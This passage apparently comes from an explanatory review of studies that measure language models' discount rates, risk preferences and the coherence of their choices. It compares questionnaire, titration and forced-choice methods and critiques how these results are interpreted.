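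This is quick, but it assumes a hyperbolic curve. The scoring doesn't test whether an exponential curve would fit better, and the two curves in the table are still close at the longest delay, which is about six months. Also, because the items have been in print since 1999, a language model may have been trained on them and on discussions of how people answer.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* gave the questionnaire to two Qwen3 models, then used each item to start a titration, which held the immediate sum and the delay fixed and searched for the later sum at which the choice flipped. A binary search finds this sum quickly by halving the range after each answer, but it assumes there is only one flip. The search went no higher than 20 times the immediate sum. The models always gave their most probable answer, so there was no gradual curve to fit,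 and a single dollar could change the choice. A model playing a heroin user in treatment took $47 today over $924 in 160 days but would wait for $925.

Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, used a list of eight questions. Option B was always 20 cents in four weeks. Option A was a payment in one week, which fell from 20 cents to 13 in one-cent steps. Instead of answering each question, the model returned the number of the first one at which it would choose B. With this format, a model can't show that it would have answered the eight questions inconsistently, or report that it would never switch. Mazyaki and colleagues call the answers revealed preferences but, like Cook and colleagues, use the term loosely.

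### Belief or taste

Even a flawless titration that gave k = 0.1 per month would not show whether the model was impatient or just had certain beliefs about money.

The most familiar of these beliefs is that money can earn interest. Anyone who can earn 5 percent a year should want at least $1,050 in 12 months, or $1,276 in 60 months, in place of $1,000 now. Expected inflation also raises the amount a person should want later. Ordinary interest and inflation rates are far too low to explain demands for $2,200 and $7,000. But they could easily explain very patient choices, because the lowest threshold in the Kirby questionnaire, 0.00016 per day, is only about 6 percent a year.

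Interest can also produce either curve. Story and colleagues show that an investor who earns compound interest should discount exponentially, while one who earns simple interest, which pays nothing on earlier interest, should discount along an exact hyperbola. In a study by Mazyaki and colleagues, one model's output justified waiting for 20 cents instead of taking 18 because the gain was 11.1 percent in three weeks, "or about 3.7% per week". Dividing the total gain by three treats it as simple interest. A model that applied this arithmetic with the same minimum weekly return at every delay would produce an exact hyperbola without any impatience.

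Models also invoke these ideas where they make no sense. *Temporal Preference Concepts* reports that Qwen3-4B chose $31 today over $85 in seven days, citing "potential inflation" as one reason. It went on to refuse $620, which inflation would justify only if prices rose twentyfold in a week.

Doubt about being paid is a more serious rival explanation, because it can account for a high discount rate and, as Tannira and Bettencourt argue, a hyperbolic shape. Suppose a promised payment has a constant hazard rate λ, the chance per month that it falls through. The probability that the promise survives for D months is e^(−λD), so someone who cares only about the expected amount of money will discount exponentially.

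But the chooser may not know λ. Suppose it considers low hazards more likely than high ones, with the exponential probability density

f(λ) = (1/k) × e^(−λ/k)

whose mean is k. The overall probability of payment is the survival probability averaged over every possible hazard:

∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λD) dλ, from λ = 0 to infinity

= (1/k) ∫ e^(−λ(1/k + D)) dλ

= (1/k) × 1 / (1/k + D)

= 1 / (1 + kD)

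This is the hyperbolic formula, a result the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou published in 1998. The curve flattens because the risky possibilities drop out of the average. A promise with a hazard of 20 percent a month has almost no chance of surviving 60 months, so nearly all the remaining probability comes from safe promises, for which another month of waiting adds little danger.

Sozou's account equates the value of a delayed reward with its expected value, so it doesn't allow for a dislike of waiting. Some human evidence supports this account. In *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, people's own estimates of their chance of being paid fell along a hyperbola as the delay grew. Story and colleagues add that people whose estimates fell faster also tended to discount more. If doubt explained all of the discounting in the worked example, the model's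 probability of payment would have to be 45 percent after one year and 14 percent after five. Those probabilities seem low for a bank and perhaps about right for a stranger, and the usual prompts don't specify who is paying.

A model's answers may also be estimates of what a person would say. When Mazyaki and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model how it had chosen to switch at question 7, it replied that it had no personal preferences or use for money and had simulated a likely human answer, mentioning research on hyperbolic discounting. Gemini first explained its switch at question 6 by the time value of money, but the switch implied a return of 33 percent in three weeks, which would turn $1 into more than $140 in a year. When asked how it knew, Gemini described its answer as hypothetical.

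Explanations like these are weak evidence, since the models wrote them after choosing. Even reasoning written before a choice can contradict it. In one trial in *Temporal Preference Concepts*, Qwen3-4B wrote that it would prefer $14 today and then answered "later". Imitation is still plausible, because published research on human discounting is the sort of text that models learn to predict. Some prompts even give the model a person to imitate. The "default" condition in *Temporal Preference Concepts* described the model as a 35-year-old adult with a stable job and average finances. The resulting k applies to that persona and may differ from the k the model would show without one.

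Finally, a model may treat the question as a request for financial advice. Ross and colleagues found that GPT-4 responded differently to gambles when it played a person of a given age than when it advised one. They did not test this with delayed payments, but a model could well advise a user to wait and still take the earlier payment when it plays the recipient.

### Controls that could separate them

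Each of these explanations predicts that the indifference point will move when a particular part of the question changes.

| Possible source of the choice | Change to the question | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about payment | Guarantee both payments | M falls toward 1 |
| Interest or inflation | State both rates, or offer something nobody can invest | M follows the stated rates, or falls toward 1 |
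| Imitation of people | Say that the reward goes to the AI model itself | M moves away from typical human answers |
| Financial advice | Ask for a choice and a recommendation separately | The two values of M differ |
| Impatience | Make all of these changes together | M stays well above 1 |

The guarantee is the most informative of these changes because pure time preference would persist even if everyone agreed that the payoffs were certain (Cavatorta and Groom, 2019). Qwen3-4B's choice of $31 over $85 is suggestive because its reasoning described both payments as guaranteed. However, this is one remark from one small model, not a controlled comparison.

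Other studies have partly applied these controls. Both options in Mazyaki and colleagues' list come with a delay, so both require some trust in the payer, although the later one carries three more weeks of risk. The job-search experiment by Cook and colleagues stated the daily risk in the prompt, which removed the uncertainty that Sozou's explanation depends on. But it also instructed the model to maximize income, so its results are a poor measure of patience.

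Mazyaki and colleagues came closest to asking models to choose for themselves. One prompt told the model to act completely as an AI agent or assistant, and another told it to forget that it was an AI and simulate a human being. The two models that responded sensibly to instructions about time, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, tended to favor later rewards when acting as an AI. But "act as an AI" also assigns a role, and a model could play it by drawing on descriptions of AIs in its training text. A further prompt, which described a national disaster with scarce resources and an uncertain future, made the same two models less patient. We can't tell why, because scarcity is a reason to need money now and uncertainty is a reason to doubt that it will come later.

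Researchers have studied stated interest rates and non-monetary rewards less. In their discounting tests, Mazeika and colleagues and Ross and colleagues varied only the sums of money and the delays. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that a rational discount rate depends on interest rates and that there is no agreed figure to compare models with. No one seems to have published a titration that makes all the changes in the table, first one at a time and then together, though it would be inexpensive to run.

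Experimenters can also give human subjects real rewards for their choices. In *Spontaneous neural activity in the three principal networks underlying delay discounting*, researchers told 310 students that they would receive the reward from one of their 27 choices, picked at random, so careless answers could cost them money. *Differential relationships between discount rates and health behaviors* cites evidence that people discount real and hypothetical rewards at similar rates, which suggests that real rewards are often unnecessary. But that evidence concerns people who know what it is like to be paid, so we can't apply it to a model that has never received money.

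Adjusting a model's choices using its own estimate of how likely the payment is may be unreliable. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026), models chose between a safe and a risky asset after seeing images unrelated to the payoffs. Positive images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points but hardly changed the models' stated probabilities. If the same is true of choices about delay, a model's stated confidence in being paid may not be the belief that drives its choice, if any belief does. *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs* (Leng and Nguyen) also reports that attitudes to risk and to time are linked inside the models, so a prompt meant to change only one may shift both.

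The controls could also mislead because a question that guarantees payment, rules out inflation and states the interest rate looks like an economics exercise, where the correct answer is to wait for the larger sum. If M fell to 1, the cause might be the removal of doubt about payment, or it might be the question's resemblance to an exercise. To tell these apart, researchers could guarantee the payment in an ordinary way, for instance by saying that the money is already in an account in the recipient's name, and check whether M falls by as much.

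## What experiments on discounting have found

Experiments have put the present value of a dollar due in a year anywhere from about 5 cents to 96 cents, depending on the model and the test. Language models looked more impatient than people in the earliest results but more patient in several later ones. Models have changed a great deal since 2023, but the tests have changed too, and the human figures used for comparison vary about as much as the models' own.

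### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) told two OpenAI models to answer as survey participants who were paid in an imaginary currency called "tokens". Each choice was between 1,000 tokens in one month and a larger payment one month to three years after that. The size of the larger payment implied a yearly return of 5 to 200 percent. At 50 percent, for example, the model could wait an extra year for 1,500 tokens.

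GPT-3.5 chose the larger, later payment 22 percent of the time and GPT-4 16 percent, but only GPT-4 weighed time against money. GPT-3.5 waited about as often for a 5 percent return as for a 200 percent return, a pattern no discount rate can describe. It could compare amounts, because its choices depended on them when both payments arrived together. Goli and Singh conclude that it chose by date first and by amount only when the dates were the same. This description is approximate, because a model that strictly followed the rule would never have waited.

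GPT-4 chose the later payment more often as the return rose, so Goli and Singh could estimate its discount rate. For payments in tokens, the estimates for two large groups of languages were about 180 and 210 percent a year, which makes a payment a year away worth roughly a third of its face value. For US dollars the rate was 119 percent, while earlier experiments with people had found 4 to 30 percent. For Danish kroner it was 129 percent, compared with 25 and 28 percent for people.

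The two groups of languages differ in how they mark the future. A German speaker can say "I go to the cinema tomorrow" in the present tense, while English usually requires "will" or "going to". Some economists have found that speakers of languages like German save more. GPT-4 was also more patient in those languages, but only slightly. Individual languages differed far more, from 29 percent of choices for the later payment in Malay to 5 percent in Russian, and their ranking changed with the model and the prompt. Grammar therefore explains little of the variation. GPT translated the prompts, so some of the differences could come from the translations.

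A year later, Ross and colleagues described language models as "much more irrational than rational" about time, but acknowledged that there is no agreed rational discount rate to judge them by.

### GPT-4o's hyperbola

The best-known discount curve comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who asked models to choose between $1,000 now and up to $30,000 within five years. GPT-4o's indifference points lay close to a hyperbola, and the best exponential curve fitted them poorly. Among the other models, those with higher scores on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, tended to fit a hyperbola better and an exponential worse. The researchers left models that discounted inconsistently out of this comparison.

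Less noise in the larger models' choices should have improved both the hyperbolic and the exponential fit, so it can't be the whole explanation. The models' discount curves probably differ too, but they could differ in steepness as well as in shape. The two formulas give almost the same values for a patient chooser. With k = 0.005 per month, a dollar in five years is worth 77 cents on the hyperbolic curve and 75 cents on an exponential curve that agrees with it at one year. With k = 0.1 per month, the figures are 14 cents and 2 cents. So the more capable models may just discount more steeply, which would make it easier to see that the exponential formula fits badly.

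Mazeika and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that the larger models "place considerable weight on future value", because a hyperbolic curve gives more weight to distant outcomes than an exponential curve does. That doesn't follow, because a hyperbolic curve can have any discount rate, k. On such a curve, a dollar in five years is worth 63 cents if k is 0.01 per month, 14 cents if k is 0.1, and less than 2 cents if k is 1.

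The hyperbolic shape implies that the weight on the future falls at an ever slower rate, so a hyperbola eventually overtakes any exponential curve, though this can take a long time. Someone who discounts exponentially at 1 percent a month values a dollar in five years at 55 cents, and puts more weight on the future than a hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.1 at every delay up to about 30 years. Judging whether a model cares much about the future therefore requires knowing its discount rate.

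### Rates that look like interest

*EconEvals* (2025) estimated discount rates for 16 models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the newest from November 2025. Each model chose on behalf of a user between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years, and gave its reasons. For the one-year delay, the later sum rose from $101 to $120 in one-dollar steps. Every model answered each question 20 times, half the time with the options reversed. The researchers then looked for the yearly interest rate that best matched each model's choices.

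The overall discount rates ranged from 3.8 percent for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with GPT-4o at 6.7 percent. When the prompt gave the user's interest rate, the models were right at least 94 percent of the time, so they could do the arithmetic. Giving the user a name hardly changed the rates. Across six models and 36 names, the choice of model accounted for 97.9 percent of the variation.

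These 16 models were far more patient than the GPT-4 of 2023. At a discount rate of 119 percent a year, GPT-4 would have chosen a later payment over $100 now only if it was at least about $107 in a month or $219 in a year. The test never offered that much at those delays, and GPT-4 would have refused every later sum, many of which the 16 models accepted.

The researchers also estimated a separate yearly rate for each delay. The table gives six examples.

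| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| o4-mini | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |

A hyperbolic chooser's yearly discount rate should fall with each longer delay. Of the 16 models, only Gemini 3 Pro Preview showed that pattern. Twelve had a higher rate at five years than at one year, the opposite of what hyperbolic discounting predicts, although some of the differences were tiny.

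GPT-4o's rate does fall at first, but too abruptly for a hyperbola. A hyperbola that starts at 12.7 percent would still be near 10 percent after five years, whereas GPT-4o's rate halved within six months and then stayed about level. A fixed penalty for having to wait at all would fit better, because it adds a lot to the yearly rate when the wait is a month and almost nothing when it is five years. *EconEvals* suggests a similar explanation, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview once gave it as a reason. It took $100 now over $105 in a month because waiting and keeping track of the payment, it said, would cost most users more than $5.

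These figures are hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's hyperbolic discounting in the earlier test. At around 6 percent a year, exponential and hyperbolic formulas would have fitted almost equally well over five years. The exponential fitted poorly, so GPT-4o probably discounted much more steeply in that test, where Mazeika and colleagues asked which outcome it preferred and allowed only a one-letter answer. When it chose for a user and explained its choice, its rate was close to an ordinary return on savings. It may have been giving the user financial advice, in which case the rate would reflect what it considered prudent for them.

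### Two results from one questionnaire

In June 2026, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* reported that language models were several times more patient than people. The researchers gave the 27-item Kirby questionnaire to two Qwen3 models, a Claude model and a Gemini model. In the default condition, the discount rate k was 0.0025 per day for Qwen3-4B and 0.0016 for the other three. Kirby's research on heroin users found rates of 0.025 for the users and 0.013 for the controls.

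Those numbers are easier to grasp as the value of a dollar in a year:

1 / (1 + 0.0016 × 365) = 0.63

1 / (1 + 0.013 × 365) = 0.17

The most patient models would value the dollar at 63 cents, and Qwen3-4B would value it at 52 cents. The human controls would value it at 17 cents, and the heroin patients at 10. These values are extrapolations, since the longest delay in the questionnaire is 186 days. At that delay, the dollar is worth 77 cents to the most patient models and 29 cents to the controls.

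But the same researchers got the opposite result when they used the questionnaire's items as starting points for titration. The median k was then 0.018 for Qwen3-4B and 0.057 for Qwen3-8B, both higher than the human controls' 0.013. At these rates, a dollar received in a year is worth 13 cents and 5 cents today, respectively.

The two methods can disagree because the questionnaire records only which option the model picks, and a single choice is little evidence of the sum at which the model would switch. A model that refuses small premiums and accepts large ones can therefore get a moderate score even if the sums at which it switches are very high.

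The titration result also has weaknesses. Qwen3-8B had a flip point on only eight of the 27 questions, so its median leaves out most of the test. The human figures came from the questionnaire, and people might also look less patient under titration. The safest conclusion is that the low questionnaire scores don't establish that these two models are patient. Nobody tested the Claude and Gemini models with titration, so the same doubt applies to them.

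### Models without a usable rate

Some models may have no discount rate. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Qwen3-4B required less compensation for longer delays than for shorter ones. A person who behaved this way might want $120 to wait a month and $110 to wait a year. Qwen3-8B showed the expected pattern, though it discounted only weakly over short delays.

Qwen3-4B's trouble seems specific to time. When the same researchers had it choose between a guaranteed sum and a gamble, it almost always picked the option with the higher average payoff. Its choices also implied that it valued each extra dollar about as much as the one before. So it could compare amounts well, and the diminishing value of extra money can't explain its odd choices about delay.

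Mazyaki and colleagues tested 12 models with their list of choices between a payment in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. Grok-3 and Gemma 3 gave the same answer in every trial, whatever character or outlook the prompt assigned. The answers from Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o varied so widely that the researchers compared these models to random number generators. GPT-4o sometimes even discounted more when the prompt told it to be future-oriented.

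This was the same November 2024 version of GPT-4o that behaved fairly consistently in *EconEvals*. The format may explain the difference. Choosing between two sums is simple, but to name a switching point on the list, a model has to work through eight comparisons without writing anything down. Scattered answers could therefore come from difficulty with the list, the lack of a stable preference, or both.

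Some models instead seem to prefer later payments. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people in 53 countries, using Laibson's β to measure the extra weight on the present and δ to measure patience after that. The models clustered at the patient end of both scales. For DeepSeek and several OpenAI models, δ was above 1, meaning they valued money more if it arrived later. Gemini's median β was 1.13, so it gave extra weight to the future, whereas people usually give it to the present.

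Those values rank the models as more patient than most countries, but they aren't simply an extreme form of human patience. A very patient person can still prefer $100 today to $100 next year. A model without that preference may be misunderstanding the question or following a rule that waiting is wise.

### What reasoning and personas change

Asking a model to reason before it chooses can make it look more or less patient. Goli and Singh found that GPT-4 took the later payment 34.5 percent of the time when it explained its thinking first, up from 16 percent when it didn't. Its discount rates for the two groups of languages fell to about 130 and 140 percent, closer to the human figures but still well above them.

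Reasoning had opposite effects on two Qwen3 models. In *Temporal Preference Concepts*, titration found a flip point for Qwen3-4B on 26 of the 27 questions without reasoning but only 10 with it, because the model often refused to wait even for 20 times the immediate sum. For example, it chose $19 today over $380 in 53 days, repeating a stock phrase about immediate access to money. For Qwen3-8B, reasoning raised the number of flip points from 8 to 12, and the researchers judged that the model weighed the trade-offs more carefully.

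These results make sense if reasoning mainly adds considerations to the text from which the model produces its answer, so that the effect depends on which considerations it adds. GPT-4's explanations fell into three broad themes: risk, other uses for the money and urgent needs. Risk took up more of the explanation as the delay grew. This is weak evidence that doubt about being paid drives some of the discounting, because a model can write about risk without its choice depending on it.

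Reasoning may help models follow instructions about time. Mazyaki and colleagues told each of 12 models to be either present-oriented or future-oriented and measured how far its discount factor moved. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both reasoning models, shifted strongly in the instructed direction. These two also became more patient when the prompt gave them the role of finance minister. Placing the chooser in Iran, Europe or the United States had no clear effect on any model.

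A persona can change the result in ways its author didn't expect. When the Qwen3 models played a heroin user in treatment, their questionnaire scores rose by a factor of about 1.6, close to the twofold difference between Kirby's patients and controls. But when Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, the same persona chose to wait on 22 of the 27 questions. Its stated reason was that delaying gratification could help with recovery. It even chose $54 in 117 days over $54 today, as practice in controlling its impulses.

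Qwen3-8B seems to have drawn on advice about recovery, whereas the human data describe how patients choose. If a model's default character also draws on advice, its discount rate could reflect what people think they should do with money more than what they actually do. That would help explain why models can look more patient than people on a questionnaire.

### Why the comparison with people changes direction

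The table converts the main results to a common measure, the value now of a dollar due in a year.

| Chooser | Test | Value of $1 in a year |
|---|---|---|
| People | Earlier dollar experiments | 77 to 96 cents |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Similar choices in dollars | 46 cents |
| 16 models from 2024 and 2025 | Choices for a user | 90 to 96 cents |
| Human controls | Kirby questionnaire | 17 cents |
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B | Kirby questionnaire | 63 cents |
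| Qwen3-4B | Titration from Kirby items | 13 cents |
| Qwen3-8B | Titration from Kirby items | 5 cents |

The two rows for people differ by more than differences between the groups could plausibly explain. Goli and Singh called GPT-4 impatient because they compared it with people who valued the dollar at 77 cents or more. If they had compared it with Kirby's controls, they would have called it patient. This holds even without extrapolating the questionnaire to a year. At 186 days, GPT-4's rate makes a dollar worth 67 cents, and the controls' rate makes it worth 29.

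Much of the variation among people may come from the size of the sums. People discount small amounts more steeply, and the questionnaire's later payments are all between $25 and $85. In Thaler's experiment, when the immediate sum was $15, the median answer implied that a dollar in a year was worth 30 cents now. If models don't share this tendency, they will tend to look patient compared with people in tests with small sums and impatient in tests with large ones. An experimenter could check this by running the same choices at $20, $200 and $20,000.

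Newer models are a second reason for the change, but they are not uniformly more patient. *EconEvals* gives the cleanest comparison because it gave every model the same test. Among Anthropic's models, the discount rate fell from 11.4 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.3 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus, and among OpenAI's it fell from 6.7 percent for GPT-4o to 4.9 percent for GPT-5. Among Google's, it rose from 7.4 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 11.3 percent for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Consistency did improve with release date, with later models tending to switch more sharply from the immediate sum to the later one.

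The range of offers and delays also limits what a test can find. In the list that Mazyaki and colleagues used, the smallest reward for patience was 20 cents instead of 19 for waiting three more weeks. Someone who discounts at 5 percent a year and someone who discounts at 100 percent would both accept that offer, so the list can't distinguish between them. It detects differences only among choosers who are more impatient than both. The offers in *EconEvals* separate 4 percent from 8 percent but would not distinguish among rates above 100 percent.

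Finally, the models were answering for different people. They chose as a survey participant in the 2023 study, as a 35-year-old with a steady job in the default questionnaire, and for an unnamed user in *EconEvals*. The human subjects chose for themselves. A fair comparison would give people and models the same sums, delays and instructions, and ask some of the people to choose for someone else.

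## Whether the choices form a coherent preference

A discount rate summarizes many choices in one number, which makes sense only if the choices are consistent with each other. Suppose a model chooses $1,000 now over $1,500 in a year, the $1,500 over $2,500 in three years, and the $2,500 over the $1,000. No ranking of the three options fits those choices, so no discount curve can fit them either.

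Economists usually require two properties of a coherent preference. Completeness means that, for any two options, the chooser either prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. When both hold for a list of options, we can give each option a number, called its utility, so that the chooser always prefers the option with the higher number.

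Another property is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that adding an option should not change the odds of picking one existing option over another. Suppose someone is choosing between $1,000 now and $1,500 in a year. Adding the option of $900 in two years, which is worse than either, should not change the odds of picking the $1,500 over the $1,000.

### The Thurstonian model

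Models often answer the same question differently on different occasions, so researchers need a version of utility that allows for wavering. Mazeika and colleagues used one named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. In this model, the utility of each outcome varies from one answer to the next around an average μ, with a spread σ. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

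where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose a kayak has μ = 1.0 and σ = 0.6, a parrot has μ = 0.4 and σ = 0.8, and a coffee mug has μ = −0.6 and σ = 0.8. The predicted choices are

kayak over parrot: Φ(0.6 / 1.00) = 73 percent

parrot over mug: Φ(1.0 / 1.13) = 81 percent

kayak over mug: Φ(1.6 / 1.00) = 95 percent

If we ask each question once, the three answers will form a cycle about 8 percent of the time by chance. But if we ask each question many times, the majority answers can't form a cycle, because the outcome with the higher average utility wins more than half the time. So a cycle counts against the Thurstonian model only if it persists when we repeat the questions.

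### The case for coherence

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked 23 models, 18 open and five proprietary, to choose between pairs of these outcomes. To fit each model's utilities, they used about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs, favoring pairs that looked close, and asked about each pair 20 times. They then checked whether the utilities predicted the model's choices on other pairs.

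The utilities predicted GPT-4o's preferred option 92 percent of the time, compared with 50.3 percent for a simulated model that answered at random. GPT-4o was also decisive, giving its favored answer 90 percent of the time on average. The random model averaged 59 percent, which is above 50 because 20 random answers rarely split evenly. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of randomly drawn triples formed a cycle. Predictive accuracy rose with scores on the MMLU knowledge test, with a correlation of 0.76.

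The larger models also handled gambles more consistently. A coherent chooser should value a 50 percent chance of $100 at the average of its utilities for $100 and for nothing. As models became more capable, the gap shrank between the utility they assigned to a gamble and the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. This held even for uncertain events whose probabilities the prompt didn't state.

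These results show that large models don't answer such questions at random. But the final checks drew pairs and triples at random from a very mixed list, so many of the comparisons must have been as easy as ranking a kayak above an asteroid strike, which almost anyone who understands the words will do. A high score on easy comparisons is weak evidence of consistency near an indifference point, and a discount rate depends on that consistency.

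### When order outweighs content

In close comparisons, the order of the options can decide the answer. Mazeika and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car. It answered "A" whichever of the two was listed first. It took the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000.

*Utility Engineering* concludes that when GPT-4o must pick a letter and answers A whichever way the two options are ordered, it is expressing indifference between them. Averaging over both orders counts such answers as an even split, and across many models this averaging made the fitted utilities much better at predicting new choices.

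Averaging is clearly right, but the improvement doesn't show that the models are expressing indifference, because removing any bias unrelated to the outcomes would improve the predictions. GPT-4o might slightly prefer the car to $3,000 but have a stronger bias toward A, and its answers would look the same as if it were indifferent.

Buchanan and Foster measured this bias directly by offering twelve models a choice between two identical investment portfolios. An unbiased chooser would pick each label half the time. Llama 3.1 8B came closest, with an average split of about 58 to 42. GPT-4o chose one label more than 99 percent of the time. Buchanan and Foster point out that the bias does no harm when the portfolios are identical. It could matter when they are nearly identical, because the order could then decide which one the model buys.

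Researchers remove the model's bias toward a label by working with log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two choice probabilities. Suppose label A adds 2 to the log-odds of an option, and the model prefers a bond portfolio to a stock portfolio by 0.5. The log-odds of choosing A are then 2.5 when A is bonds and 1.5 when A is stocks. Half the difference is 0.5, the model's true preference for bonds, even though it picks A most of the time in both orders.

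Averaging the choice frequencies shows the correct direction of the preference but understates its strength. This model would pick bonds 92 percent of the time in one order and 18 percent in the other, for an average of 55 percent. Without the order bias, it would pick them 62 percent of the time.

### Consistent rankings, unstable strengths

After this correction, the models in Buchanan and Foster's study ranked portfolios consistently. Each portfolio had a stated expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely returns vary. Every model favored a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both. Eleven of the twelve models scored above 0.95 on transitivity, where 1 is perfect, and several scored 1. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857, so about one in seven of its testable triples formed a cycle.

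The strength of the preferences was much less stable. The researchers added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the originals and measured how much this changed the odds of choosing one original over the other. Their score is 1 if the odds don't change and falls toward 0 as the change grows. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest at 0.92, which means the odds changed by a factor of about 1.2. GPT-4o scored 0.30, a change by a factor of almost 6, and Gemma 4 scored 0.12, a factor of about 15.

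A model can therefore rank options consistently and still be unreliable about how much better one is than another. This rarely changes its choice when it strongly prefers one option, but easily can when it is nearly indifferent. Discount rates are especially affected because they are estimated from the points where the model is indifferent.

The same choices showed how the models weigh risk against return. Buchanan and Foster described the value of a portfolio as

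V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ now stands for the expected return and σ for the standard deviation, both in percent. A positive β means aversion to risk. The estimates, all positive, ranged from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B.

That difference is large in practice. Suppose a safe portfolio has a 6 percent return and a standard deviation of 10 percent, and a risky one has a 12 percent return and a standard deviation of 30 percent. With Qwen's β, the safe portfolio is worth 5.6 and the risky one 8.8. With Ministral's, they are worth about 4.5 and 0.1. A client who left the decision to Qwen would therefore get the risky portfolio, while Ministral would choose the safe one.

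Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to a chosen risk tolerance. They picked a target β, calculated how likely a chooser with that β would be to pick each portfolio, and trained the model to reproduce those probabilities. They used two targets, 0.0001, which is almost risk-neutral, and 0.0045, both well below the model's original value of about 0.009. Their success suggests that a default preference can be consistent enough to measure and still be easy to replace.

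### Exchange rates between lives

The most widely discussed results in *Utility Engineering* are exchange rates between human lives. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare outcomes in which various numbers of people from different groups survive a terminal illness. They report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

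To calculate these rates, they fitted a curve for each group that gives the utility of saving N people:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Here a is the extra utility from saving more people, and b captures how much the model favors the group. Two outcomes are equally good when their utilities match. If both groups have the same a, this happens when

N₁ / N₂ = e^((b₂ − b₁) / a)

The slope a is in the denominator of the exponent, so the exchange rate depends heavily on how much the number of lives affects the model's choices. If the gap between b₁ and b₂ is 0.46, the exchange rate is about 1.6 lives to one when a is 1, and about ten to one when a is 0.2. A high exchange rate can therefore come from a strong preference between nationalities, or from a slight preference combined with little sensitivity to how many people survive.

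The wording of the question also matters. Given two observations, models had to choose which "implied state of the world" they would prefer. The prompt didn't specify that choosing one group meant letting the other die, so a model could treat the options as two pieces of news and choose the better one. News that someone in Norway has survived a famine is partly bad, because it implies that there is a famine in Norway. Preferring news of a survivor elsewhere would not mean valuing Norwegians less.

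In an informal rerun with the published code, each option also stated that the people in the other group would die, which made the trade-off explicit. GPT-4o's exchange rate between Christian and atheist lives fell from about 5.9 to 1.4, and its rate between American and Japanese lives fell from about 6.2 to 1.7, though the order of the groups stayed the same.

Mazeika replied that the original wording was deliberate and that the new wording describes different states of the world, so the utilities should differ. The published paper also notes that the outcomes have meaning only relative to a baseline, and each model can assume its own. This is a fair defense of the utilities, but it weakens the interpretation. If the utilities measure how welcome a piece of news is, they don't measure how many Americans GPT-4o would let die to save one Japanese person. Mazeika also said that the exchange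 rates move much closer to 1 when models reason before answering, and agreed that a model has no single utility function.

Mazeika and colleagues tested other changes to the questions with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, relabeled the options, rephrased the questions and placed them after long passages of software engineering work. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly.

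Those checks are compatible with the rerun. Their changes were meant to preserve the question's meaning, while the rerun specified something the original had left open. A correlation across a varied list also mostly reflects large differences, such as that between a disaster and a small gift, so the utilities can correlate almost perfectly even if the small gaps between nationalities shrink. The exchange-rate formula magnifies those small gaps.

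### When models may decline to choose

Mazeika and colleagues used decisiveness as a proxy for complete preferences, but any model can look decisive when a forced-choice format gives it no alternative to choosing.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare pairs of values from a set of 16, such as truthfulness and privacy. Instead of choosing one, the models could answer that the two were equal or that it depends. The share of these neutral answers ranged from 48.2 to 100 percent. Qwen3-8B mostly answered that it depends.

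The models also chose between actions in detailed moral dilemmas. Many again gave neutral answers when they could. Variants of Mistral 3 8B did so in nearly every dilemma, which left too few choices to build a ranking.

Allowing neutral answers made some rankings more informative. Mahajan and colleagues dropped these answers from the comparisons of abstract values and ranked the values by the remaining choices. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between this ranking and its forced choices in the dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. The model's forced answers about abstract values had apparently mixed real priorities with arbitrary picks. When models could stay neutral in the dilemmas as well, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below, because so few choices were left.

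The Thurstonian model can represent neutrality as an even split, but that treats "it depends" as if it meant "equal". Someone who finds a car and $3,000 exactly equal should take the money if we add $100, while someone who can't compare them may still be unable to choose. Researchers could test models for this difference by slightly improving one option after a neutral answer and checking whether the model then chooses it.

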